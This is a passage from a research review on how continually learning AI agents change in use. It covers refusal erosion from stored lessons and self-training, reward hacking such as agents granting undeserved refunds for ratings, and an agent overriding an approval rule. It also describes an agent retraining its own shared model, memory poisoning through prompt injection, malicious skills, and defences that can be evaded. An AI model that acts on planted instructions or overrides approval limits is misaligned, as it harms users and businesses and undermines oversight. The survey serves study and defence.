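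Similar first scores don't guarantee similar knowledge, either. Two models might both fail at first on an optimisation problem because they misread the file format. Both correct this after seeing the error message, but one may already know the best algorithm from training while the other has to discover it. The first would appear to learn faster, although most of its improvement came from what Chollet would call priors.

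More frequent submission doesn't fully explain why newer models improve more. Some do submit more often, but a larger share of the newer models' submissions also sets a new best score, so they get more out of each attempt. It is harder to tell whether they learn faster or know more at the start, though either would make them more useful.

When learning is measured in hours, the results also depend on how the model is served. Faster serving gives the agent time for more attempts, and interruptions leave time for fewer. GPT-5.4 had many interruptions in the second half of its 12-hour runs. *EdgeBench* treats these differences as part of real use, which is reasonable for a customer choosing a product but less so for someone comparing how models learn. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions instead, which has the opposite limitation of ignoring time.

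The same model can therefore look very different on the two benchmarks. Opus 4.8 had the highest average on *EdgeBench* but scored 1.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 at about the same time. It had files, tools and a million tokens of context on *EdgeBench*, but only its notes on ARC-AGI-3.

### Learning within a task and across jobs

Both benchmarks start every task from scratch, as METR does. A fast learner in this sense might be no better in June than in January if its harness saved nothing or saved the wrong things.

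An evaluator could combine this kind of measurement with the gain across a task sequence by drawing two learning curves for a new job, one for an agent with its earlier experience and one for the same agent without it. If experience cut tmid from two hours to one and left the ceiling at 60 and β at 1, the experienced agent would score 40 after two hours and the other would score 30. After 12 hours, the scores would be 55.4 and 51.4. Scoring only the finished work would therefore show a gain of 4 points, while a developer who needed the report after two hours would gain 10.

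## How ordinary use can change an agent's behaviour

The experience that makes an agent better at its job can also change behaviour that the job score does not measure, such as how often it refuses harmful requests. By June, the company's assistant might write the sales report in half the time, but also be more likely to export customer records without checking who is asking for them.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" to describe cases where an agent's own learning changes its behaviour in ways nobody intended, with undesirable or harmful results. This can happen without an attacker, just from the agent doing its work, getting feedback and keeping what seems to help.

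### Ability and tendency

If an agent carries out more harmful requests in June than it did in January, it may have become more willing to attempt them, or it may be just as willing as before but better at completing them. A single success rate does not distinguish a change in tendency from a change in ability.

Agents can also lose ability. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found that agents lost skills they had already mastered when they revised their workflows, skills, memories or weights. When they revised memories, the average loss on earlier tasks was 2.3 per cent, and protecting memories that had a good record reduced it to 0.7 per cent. Forgetting a skill, such as how to write a query, makes an agent less useful but does not make it less cautious.

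In one experiment by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B repaired ordinary software for three rounds and wrote down the strategies that worked. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context window. It refused 99.4 per cent of the requests without the strategies and 54.4 per cent with them, while the share for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. With the strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining 25 per cent. Measuring only harmful output would therefore understate the change in the agent's willingness to comply, and a more capable model with the same notes might have succeeded more often.

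The evidence for the different routes to such changes varies a lot. In the table, "observed" means the change happened in real use, and "argued" means researchers have given reasons to expect it.

| Route | What it could look like at work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons erode refusals | Notes on how to finish jobs make the agent quicker to start a harmful one | Shown in experiments |
| Rewards favour bad conduct | The agent offers refunds unasked because customers rate them highly | Observed in a mild form, and shown in experiments |
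| Narrow training has broad effects | Training on careless code changes the agent's answers on other subjects | Shown with specially chosen data, argued for ordinary use |
| Reflection revises goals | The agent settles a conflict between two instructions and saves its conclusion | Argued |
| Habits spread between copies | One agent's note changes what every other agent does | Observed with people as go-betweens, argued for shared memory |
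| An agent retrains its own model | A routine repair replaces the weights that several services use | Shown in an experiment |

### Lessons that erode refusals

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of stored lessons. The researchers gave seven models harmless tasks, either on websites or in a simulated household. After each task, the agent stored a short lesson. The researchers then gave it harmful tasks and let it retrieve the three most relevant lessons at each step, without changing the model's weights at any point.

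When the lessons came from a fixed set of earlier tasks, the share of harmful tasks that the agents carried out rose in all 21 combinations of model and test, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. Such a consistent rise is hard to explain by chance, though a rise of a few points for one model could be due to chance.

Lessons also make the prompt longer, and models sometimes behave worse with long prompts. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with extra system instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful web tasks that five of the models carried out, this time with lessons that the agents collected as they worked.

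| Model | No lessons | Lessons from harmless tasks | Extra instructions of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The extra length made little difference, so the content of the lessons must have caused most of the rise. Similarly, in the household test, retrieving more lessons at a time made GPT-4o's behaviour worse, although each lesson was harmless by itself.

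Zhao and colleagues think this happens because nearly all the lessons describe how to get something done. The company's assistant might have a dozen notes on exporting customer tables, all from legitimate reports. If someone then asks it to send every customer's home address to a private account, the notes provide the steps, but none describes a case where it was right to stop.

The researchers also read cases in which lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most involved this kind of push towards action. In some, the lesson had only taught the agent the correct output format, which let it complete a task it had previously failed. These formatting cases made up at most 17 per cent of the changes on the web test but between 18 and 39 per cent on the household test. They look like gains in ability, so the household figures probably overstate how much caution the agents lost.

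In tests every 20 steps, the rate of harmful behaviour rose early and did not return to its starting level in any model. It rose further in runs of more than 800 steps. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect could be quite different in current models.

A harness that prunes its notes could add to the problem. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that if an agent keeps the memories that help it complete tasks, it will gradually lose the ones that matter for safety. For example, a note such as "ask before changing the live database" slows the agent down every week and might prevent one accident a year. The note looks bad when judged by task success, and once it is deleted, the agent has no record of the rule. The argument is plausible, but the size of this loss in commercial products is unknown.

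### Erosion without task notes

An agent can start refusing fewer harmful requests even when it stores no lessons about particular jobs. Shao and colleagues let a program revise the steps a model followed to solve coding problems. The program tried 20 revisions and kept the one with the best results, in which the model generated three answers and then selected one. The model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, and its rate of harmful output rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent.

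The new workflow looks harmless, but simple arithmetic suggests how it could reduce refusals. If the model refuses 36.3 per cent of the time and makes three independent attempts, it will refuse on all three only 0.363³, or 4.8 per cent, of the time. A selection step that always preferred an answer to a refusal would therefore produce nearly the whole drop without any change in the model. This calculation is approximate because attempts at the same request are not really independent. Shao and colleagues did see the selection step behave in this way when it chose a program that made a malicious connection over a less complete one that only simulated the connection.

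Changing the weights can have a similar effect. In Absolute Zero, a model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them, and trains on the results. Shao and colleagues tested several models trained this way, and every one gave fewer safe responses afterwards. The decline was gradual over 200 training steps. After an agent that operates a computer had practised on its own failures, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing sites.

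These results are weaker evidence about commercial assistants than they first appear, because some of the Absolute Zero models started as base models, which have not normally been trained to refuse requests. They therefore had less refusal behaviour to lose than a finished assistant does, and may have lost it more easily. However, the researchers also tested a finished assistant, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and its safety score also fell after it trained on planning tasks it had generated.

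### Rewards for the wrong thing

Composer, an agent in a live product, learned to protect its reward without doing the work. It made broken tool calls and asked too many clarifying questions, though neither habit was dangerous.

Memory can have the same effect without any training. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In one medical case, the history given to an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that reassuring people and suggesting deep breathing had been successful. The agent gave the same advice to a user who had been shot.

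Across seven models, the agents took an action that served the record and harmed the user or the business in an average of 71.8 per cent of cases. With no memory, they never did so, which is strong evidence that the stored experience caused the behaviour. The researchers wrote these histories to make a bad shortcut look good, so the results do not show how often ordinary work would produce such a record.

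In a further test, closer to ordinary use, a simulated customer service agent handled 100 rounds of requests, and the researchers gave it ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and from then on it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings. The exact timing means little because the test used only one agent and ten questions. Still, the result suggests that a single event can abruptly change an agent that learns through notes, whereas the decline from self-training was gradual.

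Jackson and colleagues argued that users would put a stop to this in practice, because people who want their work done will object when an agent cheats. That is reasonable if the person giving the feedback is also the one harmed by the cheating. But a customer who receives an undeserved refund has no reason to complain, and the company that pays for it isn't in the conversation.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a forum post, argues more broadly that agents, like people, can pick up bad habits from their work. Employees who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people who negotiate for a living often get better at manipulation. Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that reward such habits, but afterwards the training data comes from the agent's work, which nobody has selected to encourage good behaviour. The post cites the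 simulated student whose agent learned to make homework look less AI-written as an early example of a poor incentive.

As a remedy, Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. The rate of harmful shortcuts fell from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. In the coding experiment, a similar instruction raised the refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4.

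### Narrow training with broad effects

In the experiments so far, the agent's bad behaviour was fairly close to what it had learned. Training on a narrow subject can also change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the best-known example, a model trained on insecure code then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues reported this result in 2025, and Shao and colleagues describe it.

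Someone chose that insecure code for the experiment, but ordinary use might supply similar material, since agents also write insecure code without being asked to. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks, in which the agent could make a tool for the first task and reuse it for a second, more sensitive one. On average, 65.5 per cent of the second tasks ended unsafely, because the tool was flawed or because the agent left out a check when using it. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

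The 65.5 per cent figure has no comparison with agents that wrote fresh code for the second task, and they might have been just as careless. But it makes it plausible that if a vendor trains a model on the code that users accept, some of that code will be insecure, because users don't notice every flaw. It is still unproved that a modest share of careless code, among much more good code, would change the model's character as concentrated bad code did.

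Narrow training does not always affect a model's other behaviour. *What Happens When a Model Thinks It Is AGI?* describes training models to claim that they are artificial general intelligence, then looking for worse behaviour elsewhere. On two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, the differences from control models were +0.25 and −0.10, both within the margin of error. Earlier work had also found weaker effects in open models when only small adapters were trained. The effect seems to depend on the training content, the model and the training method, which makes it hard for outsiders to predict.

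### Reflection that revises goals

An agent could also change its own priorities by reasoning about them. Suppose a company tells its assistant to finish overnight jobs without waking anybody and to get approval before changing live data. One night, a job requires a change to live data, and the assistant would have to wake someone to get approval. It decides that leaving the job unfinished would do more harm than making the change without approval. It makes the change and saves its conclusion in a note, which it uses as its starting point the next night.

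*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that a more far-reaching version is possible, which it calls value systematisation, where the agent comes to treat its values as special cases of something simpler. People do this too. Utilitarians, for example, begin with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about total welfare, which sometimes leads them to conclusions that most people reject.

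The post gives several reasons to expect agents to reflect on their goals. Instructions such as "be helpful" and "be harmless" conflict. Some situations are so new that it is unclear what anyone would want. A change in how an agent understands the world can also change what seems worth valuing. For example, the philosopher Derek Parfit's view of personal identity led him to question giving special weight to one's own future. Developers may also encourage reflection. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic writes that it hopes Claude will examine its core values and find that it endorses them.

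The post argues that an agent that can plan will already have the habit of questioning goals, because planning involves dropping some subgoals in favour of others. This is its response to the objection that an agent can think about how to do a job without asking whether the job is worth doing. The post acknowledges that it is less clear whether this habit would extend to the agent's highest-level goals, and that other researchers disagree. It also accepts that some changes to an agent's goals would be improvements.

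All of this is argument, and its weakest step is the one from revising a plan to revising a purpose. The part about persistence is sound, because agents already save conclusions from one session to the next. A person can read those conclusions if they are in a text file, but the reasoning behind them is becoming harder to follow. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An agent could therefore save a short instruction without writing down the reasoning behind it.

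### Habits that spread between copies

If customer service agents share a memory store, such as those in Anthropic's Managed Agents, one agent's mistaken belief about refunds could spread to the others without any special mechanism.

In the cases observed so far, chatbot personas have relied on people to spread them. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, which *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses, describes personas that persuaded users to call them up in other chats, share prompts that would recreate them, and post descriptions of them online. With shared memory or shared weight updates, personas would not need users to copy them.

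Alex Mallen, whom the post also cites, argues that the values most likely to spread are among the most dangerous. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to shape what later copies learn, while an agent that only wants to finish today's report does not. Over many rounds of copying, the desire for long-term influence would therefore become more common. But some copy would first have to acquire that desire, and no agent in the misevolution experiments above was reported to have done so. Ordinary bad habits, such as giving undeserved refunds, can spread even if no copy wants long-term influence.

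### A coding agent that replaced its own model

Copies of an agent that share weights can all change at once. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), by the AI security company Irregular, describes an experiment in which a coding agent caused such a change during routine maintenance.

The coding agent and the application it had to maintain both used the same open-weights model, meaning one that an organisation can download and run itself. The application translated plain-language requests into an invented query language, and at first it got none of the test queries right. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving wrong answers and asked it to fix the problem. The instructions did not mention training.

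The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights and training tools, and it could deploy a new version. It identified the shared model as the cause of the errors, trained it further and replaced the original with the new version. The new version then served the application's users and all future sessions of the coding agent.

Whether agents proposed training depended on the model and the circumstances. They were more likely to propose it when they had access to weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the application's own code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. How often agents propose training is therefore a poor guide to how often a replacement model would go into service.

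Irregular also demonstrated two side effects. The retrained model could memorise sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the source. In another demonstration, the agent's training removed a refusal that the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and agent that used the model. For instance, if the company's assistant retrained a shared model on order records, a chatbot in another department might be able to repeat a customer's details.

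Irregular chose a setting in which retraining was a sensible repair. The task used an invented language that the model could not have learned in training, and the agent had everything it needed to train the model on it. The study shows that an agent can retrain a model without being told to, but the setup favoured retraining too strongly to estimate how often this would happen in ordinary companies. The agent also doesn't need to want to change itself. It treated the model as another faulty component, and nobody had told it not to change that component.

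### Can safety training survive further learning?

Until now, developers have taught a model to behave well near the end of its training and then kept its weights fixed, so no later learning could override that safety training. If an agent keeps learning after deployment, what it learns may override the safety training, unless that training also shapes how the model responds to later lessons.

The best evidence that ordinary use might change an agent's behaviour comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It did one of these things 22 per cent of the time. Training it on examples of good conduct in very similar dilemmas reduced this only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell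 to about 3 per cent.

The more surprising result came from training on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model only gives advice. A small set of these conversations brought the rate down to about 1 per cent, the same result as a set of direct examples 28 times as large, even though in the test the model itself had to act, with tools and no adviser. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate, broader audit, which suggests that it had learned something more general than how to pass one test.

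Kutasov and colleagues then tested whether such improvements last. They prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, training three of them on documents about Claude's constitution, and put all four through further reinforcement learning. The versions trained on those documents kept their advantage, and behaviour continued to improve.

That test covers continued training but not learning from use, because the later training rewarded harmlessness and so reinforced the earlier training. A customer service agent that earns high ratings for refunds is instead rewarded for behaviour that conflicts with its earlier training. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not believe their methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to cheat where its training encourages cheating.

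Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) offer a reason for hope in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on documents about the principles the models should follow, before the usual training in good behaviour. Two models with identical later training could end up with different values if they had been trained on different documents, so earlier training can evidently influence what a model learns from later examples. But those later examples also taught good behaviour, which workplace feedback may not.

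Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, is more pessimistic than Kutasov and colleagues, who are also at Anthropic. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues partly agree. They found that the obvious method, training on cases like the test, did not improve results on separate audits, but they claim that some other methods do much better. Lindsey's post sets out research priorities and does not test an agent that keeps learning, so neither source shows what six months of customer ratings would do to a well-trained model.

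One possible remedy is to repeat the safety training regularly. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that a vendor that updates its model daily could add a little character training before each release. In the closest experiment to this, Shao and colleagues gave one of their self-trained models a round of safety training afterwards. Its share of safe responses rose only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before self-training. But the model was small, and regular safety training from the start might work better than one round afterwards.

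### Lessons that make an agent safer

Experience can also make agents more cautious. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks in with the agents' ordinary ones and controlled what the agents stored about the harmful tasks. The agents' behaviour kept getting worse when the stored lessons recorded only how they had carried out those tasks. Most of this deterioration disappeared when the lessons included refusals, even mixed with records of compliance.

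As a side effect, the agents completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they had begun to refuse those as well. An assistant that remembers refusing to send addresses to a private account may also refuse to send them to the delivery firm. A better lesson would record why the first request was wrong.

Some systems try to learn this kind of distinction. One is EchoSafe, described in the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026). It stores its reflections on earlier cases and uses them to judge whether a new request, which may include images, is safe in context. The survey treats EchoSafe as evidence that memory can improve safety decisions, but not as a guarantee that agents with ordinary text notes will improve.

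The most useful lessons an assistant learns at a company may be the limits that company sets on what it can do. A developer might tell the assistant in February never to email customers without approval, a rule that general safety training could not have included. An assistant that stores the rule is safer for this company in June than it was in January. The misevolution experiments could not have detected this improvement because they tested agents on general lists of harmful requests, not on limits set by a particular user.

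## Tampering with what an agent learns

Attackers can deliberately change an agent through the same notes, skills and weight updates that can change it by accident. Agents read a lot of material their users did not write, such as emails, web pages and suppliers' documents. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in this material, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The attack ends with the session if the agent has no memory, but if the agent saves the instructions as a note, a single exposure can affect its work on a different task weeks later. When several people share a memory store, the note can also affect users who never opened the original material.

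*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an attacker puts a payment instruction, marked as valid until 30 June, into a new supplier's paperwork. An agent reviews the paperwork on 30 May and saves the payment details as the supplier's preference, but leaves out the expiry date. On 13 July it sends a payment to the out-of-date account. The user's request that day is ordinary, so a filter that checks only the request would find nothing wrong.

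Besides planting memories, attackers can publish skills that hide harmful behaviour, or steer an agent gradually through requests that each look harmless.

### Planted memories

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who controls only a document the user asks the assistant to read. The attacker can't see the memory store and takes no part in later conversations. The paper measures how often six models stored a false memory about the user, and how often the memory then affected a new session.

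| Model | Stored a false preference or belief | Stored a memory meant to change its actions | Acted on such a memory in a related task, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

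Sonnet 4.6 was much safer than the other models, mainly because it rarely stored memories meant to change its actions. Once such a memory was stored, a separate model that selected memories retrieved it for 94 per cent of related tasks, and Sonnet usually acted on it. Multiplying the rates of storage, retrieval and action gives the full attack a success rate of about 4 per cent against Sonnet. Across the six models, the full attack succeeded in 3 to 66 per cent of related agent tasks and in at most 5 per cent of unrelated ones.

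The harness accounts for some of these differences. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers gave it a memory set-up like Claude's or Gemini's. They also tried some of their attacks on the live ChatGPT and Claude websites, where each assistant stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. These results show that real products are vulnerable, but they don't give a typical success rate because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked.

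*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed a planted memory for longer. The attacker adds text to one of the agent's tool results, then does nothing more. The agent goes on with ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, using one of five memory systems. The table gives the share of later tasks in which GPT-5.6 Luna did what the attacker wanted.

| Memory system | What it stores | Basic text | Text tuned to the memory system | After about 50 ordinary conversations |
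|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | A graph of related facts | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | Layers, including a core that stays in context | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | Facts linked to records of past sessions | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

The last column comes from runs that mixed all four kinds of work, which also weakened the attack, so the earlier conversations explain only part of the drop. Those conversations helped mostly by competing with the planted memory for retrieval. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) reports that one malicious record among 100 harmless ones still took effect more than 90 per cent of the time. A full memory store therefore offers some protection, but only if the search doesn't retrieve the malicious entry.

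Planted memories did not reliably fade with time either. In runs of up to 60 sessions, the attack weakened in four of the systems, but with Letta it still affected about 15 per cent of tasks more than 30 sessions later. The memories also spread, because an agent that acts on a planted instruction may write a new note about what it did that repeats the instruction. With A-MEM and the tuned text, 63 per cent of the sessions that retrieved the instruction retrieved at least one of these copies.

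The features that make memory useful also make it easier to attack. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model in two harnesses against an attacker who controlled only outside content. OpenClaw stored the attacker's instruction in 34 per cent of cases, and 17 per cent of the stored instructions affected a later session. Hermes stored the instruction in 67 per cent of cases, and 65 per cent of those stored affected a later session. Hermes saves more freely and puts its memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent searches for them. Claude Code's index file also loads at the start of every session, so any false entry in the loaded part would be in context from the first request.

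### Malicious skills

An installed skill usually runs with all the permissions of the user who installed it. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how many published skills abuse those permissions. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two community registries, and an automatic search for suspicious patterns flagged 4,287. They ran these in isolated containers that held fake access keys as bait, and 762 behaved suspiciously. After reading the code and logs, they confirmed that 157 were malicious, or about one in 630 of the skills collected.

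Most of the 157 malicious skills either stole passwords and keys or contained hidden instructions that manipulated the agent. One actor, who imitated well-known brands, had published 54.1 per cent of them. The registries removed them all after the researchers reported them. The real number of malicious skills was probably higher, because the researchers did not run the other 94,093 skills. The containers they used for testing also stopped after 60 seconds, so a skill that waited longer before doing harm could have passed.

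Automatic scanners, by contrast, flag too many skills. On three marketplaces, they marked between 6.0 and 46.8 per cent of skills as suspicious. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,887 flagged cases with the software projects they came from, and only 15 still looked suspicious. A company that blocked every flagged skill would therefore lose many harmless ones. The paper also found 121 listed skills in seven abandoned projects that an attacker could take over, so a skill that was safe when the company reviewed it may later become unsafe.

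An attacker doesn't need to publish a skill if the agent writes its own. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026) describes attacks in which an agent learns a harmful procedure from interactions the attacker has influenced. In Dash and colleagues' test, Hermes saved a harmful step in a new skill in 58 per cent of attempts. They argue that later revisions could entrench the step, because the agent treats anything that ran without an error as correct. Ding and colleagues found no benchmark that follows a skill through several rounds of revision, so it is unclear how often revisions entrench a harmful step.

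### Slow steering

Gradual steering is harder to detect because no single message has to contain a harmful instruction. For example, Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that a series of harmless-looking chemistry tutoring requests could slowly shift what a system refuses to do, but they did not test this.

The closest measured evidence comes from *Beyond Similarity* (2026), in which the attacker is the agent's own user. The user first builds up memories of an innocent hobby, job or research project, then makes a harmful request that seems to fit them. On average, 3.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without memory and about 18 to 25 per cent with it. This is good evidence that harmless-looking memories can weaken refusals, but weaker evidence for slow steering, because the memories changed how the agent interpreted one request and may not have changed its behaviour more generally.

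*Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a way to measure a general shift in an agent's behaviour. The agent sees a series of past questions whose correct answer is always option C, then takes an ordinary multiple-choice test. The steering gain is the relative increase in how often it chooses C. If that rate rose from 25 to 40 per cent, the steering gain would be 60 per cent, even though none of the past answers was false.

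### Checking memories before the agent uses them

The simplest defence is to tell the agent not to save memories from outside material. With the best version that Pulipaka and colleagues tried, Kimi K2.6 stored 6.2 per cent of the false preferences and beliefs, down from 95.0 per cent. When they adapted the attack to the defence, the share rose to 64.6 per cent. Against GPT-5.5, the adapted attack succeeded 15.2 per cent of the time.

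Detectors built for prompt injection miss many planted memories because a false memory can look like an ordinary fact. The best detector in Dash and colleagues' test caught 84 per cent of attacks that contained explicit instructions, but only 42.5 per cent of those written as facts or as records of past work.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested a more thorough review on email assistants. Their attacker could only send emails and calendar invitations. With no defence, the assistants stored about 98 per cent of the planted memories, and about 60 per cent changed what the assistant did. The defence has a model score each proposed memory, and an ordinary program then applies a fixed rule. In the middle of its three levels, the risk is

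type × (1 − origin)

Type is 1.0 for an instruction and 0.1 for contact information. Origin is 1.0 for a statement by the user and 0.2 for an untrusted email. An instruction in an untrusted email has a risk of 1.0 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, which is above the limit of 0.6, so the program rejects it. But a colleague's supposed new address in the same email has a risk of only 0.08, even though a false address could lead the agent to send confidential messages to a stranger. This may partly explain why the middle level still let in 70 to 84 per cent of planted memories with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

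The strictest level also checks whether a memory could redirect messages or contradicts the agent's stored memories. Combined with a second check at retrieval, it reduced successful attacks to below 12 per cent on average for three of the four models, and to 20 per cent for the small Llama 3.1 8B. For most models, the similarity of A-MEM's answers to the correct ones fell only slightly, by at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, though Llama blocked many legitimate memories. The checks also need extra model calls whenever the agent saves or retrieves a memory. Torres and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the defence, and Pulipaka and colleagues' results suggest that such attackers would succeed more often.

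### Sources, separate stores and expiry dates

A review like this depends on knowing where a memory came from, which security researchers call its provenance. The system in *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) records which agent created each memory, how it arrived, how far the system trusted that agent at the time, and every later change. If a compromised agent wrote bad entries, reviewers can use these records to find all of them.

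*memorywire* (2026) tested seven procedures for cleaning up a memory store with 30 planted entries. The score combines how many planted entries a procedure removes, how much useful memory it keeps and whether the planted entries come back. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64 out of 1. However, this method would also delete correct facts, such as those in a supplier's email. It also failed on hostile instructions inside otherwise genuine memories from trusted sources, which a person has to sort out.

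An accurate record of a memory's source may not reveal tampering. *Is it my preference?* (2026) describes an attack in which a post truthfully states someone else's preference, and the agent saves it as its own user's. The record still names the right publisher. Logs can also leave out too much. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) points out that a log listing only "recall a fact, draft an email, send it" looks the same whichever fact the agent recalled. An investigator needs a record of which entries each search returned.

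Giving each user a separate memory store prevents a memory planted through one person's document from reaching a colleague, but it doesn't protect the person who opened the document. It also stops useful corrections from spreading. A company could instead let everyone read a shared store but allow only a few people to add to it. This keeps most of the benefit of sharing if those people have time to review what others propose.

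An expiry date would have prevented the July payment in Chen and colleagues' example, as long as the agent saved the date with the instruction. Their study does not measure how much expiry dates help in general. Good lessons would expire too, so the company's assistant might have to relearn every few months that a column stores prices in cents. If each copy gets a new date, an instruction that the agent keeps copying may never expire, so copies should keep the original's date.

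### Rollback and repair

If a planted memory gets through, the company can delete it or restore an earlier version of the store. Deletion works well when someone knows exactly what to delete. *MemPoison* (2026) removed the planted item from the store and reran the same request, and over 90 per cent of the affected answers returned to normal.

Chen and colleagues gave agents the harder job of repairing their own memory without being told which entry was bad. They tested 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model on 310 cases. The agents removed or corrected the malicious content in 86.3 per cent of cases, but did so without losing any required good memories in only 56.1 per cent of cases. Results depended heavily on the harness. With GPT-5.5 and A-MEM, the success rate was 93 per cent in OpenClaw and 24 per cent in Hermes.

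Bad entries also get harder to find afterwards as their number grows. The audit method in *MemAudit* (2026) stopped the attack completely when up to 20 per cent of the memories were malicious, but failed at 24 per cent. With that many malicious memories, restoring an older version may be better.

Restoring a version from February removes everything the assistant has learned since, good and bad. Anthropic's Managed Agents guarantees old versions for only 30 days, so if a memory planted in February is discovered in June, there may be no version left from before it was planted. Restoring the memory store also does not recover money the agent has already sent.

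*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that even after the bad entry is deleted, its content can survive in summaries, search indexes and copies. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* says a repair should trace everything derived from the entry and state which parts nobody could check. If the agent learns through its weights, the vendor has to remove the affected adapter or return to an earlier version of the model. Few systems are ready for this. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it took.

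### Testing for delayed effects

A conventional prompt injection test checks whether the agent misbehaves in the session where it meets the hostile text. For an agent with memory, the evaluator must plant the text, give the agent ordinary work for a while, and then set a task in which the text could matter. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) separately measures whether planted items survive a dormant period and whether they enter an agent's prompt. If an item survives but never enters the prompt, the agent may pass the test but fail later if the search settings change.

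A test for tampering needs more than one later session. In Yang and colleagues' runs with a long history, Memora's agent followed the planted instruction in only 5.3 per cent of later tasks, but did so at least once in 45 per cent of runs. A test with a single follow-up task would have missed most of the affected agents. The later tasks should include unrelated work and, if the store is shared, tasks from other users.

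The evaluator also has to confirm that the planted item caused the behaviour. They can delete the item, then repeat the task with both the cleaned agent and a copy that never received the item. If the copy misbehaves just as often, the attack was not the cause. If only the cleaned agent misbehaves, something derived from the item probably remains. Both agents should then return to ordinary work before another test, because a leftover summary may have no effect until the agent uses it to write its next note.

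## Testing how an agent may change

An evaluator who looks for a planted memory is checking for one particular change. Before the January release, the vendor of the company's assistant needs broader assurance that months of ordinary work will not give the assistant a dangerous ability or make it stop refusing dangerous requests.

### From a test result to a claim about use

Suppose evaluators test in December whether an AI assistant can break into a computer network. It fails every time, so they report that it lacks the ability. Anyone who relies on that report in June infers that the assistant still lacks it. That inference is justified only if the assistant really lacked the ability in December and is still the same system in June.

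The premise about December can be false even for a frozen system, because the evaluators may have missed a request that would have worked. Learning undermines the premise about June, as Barez argues in the essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

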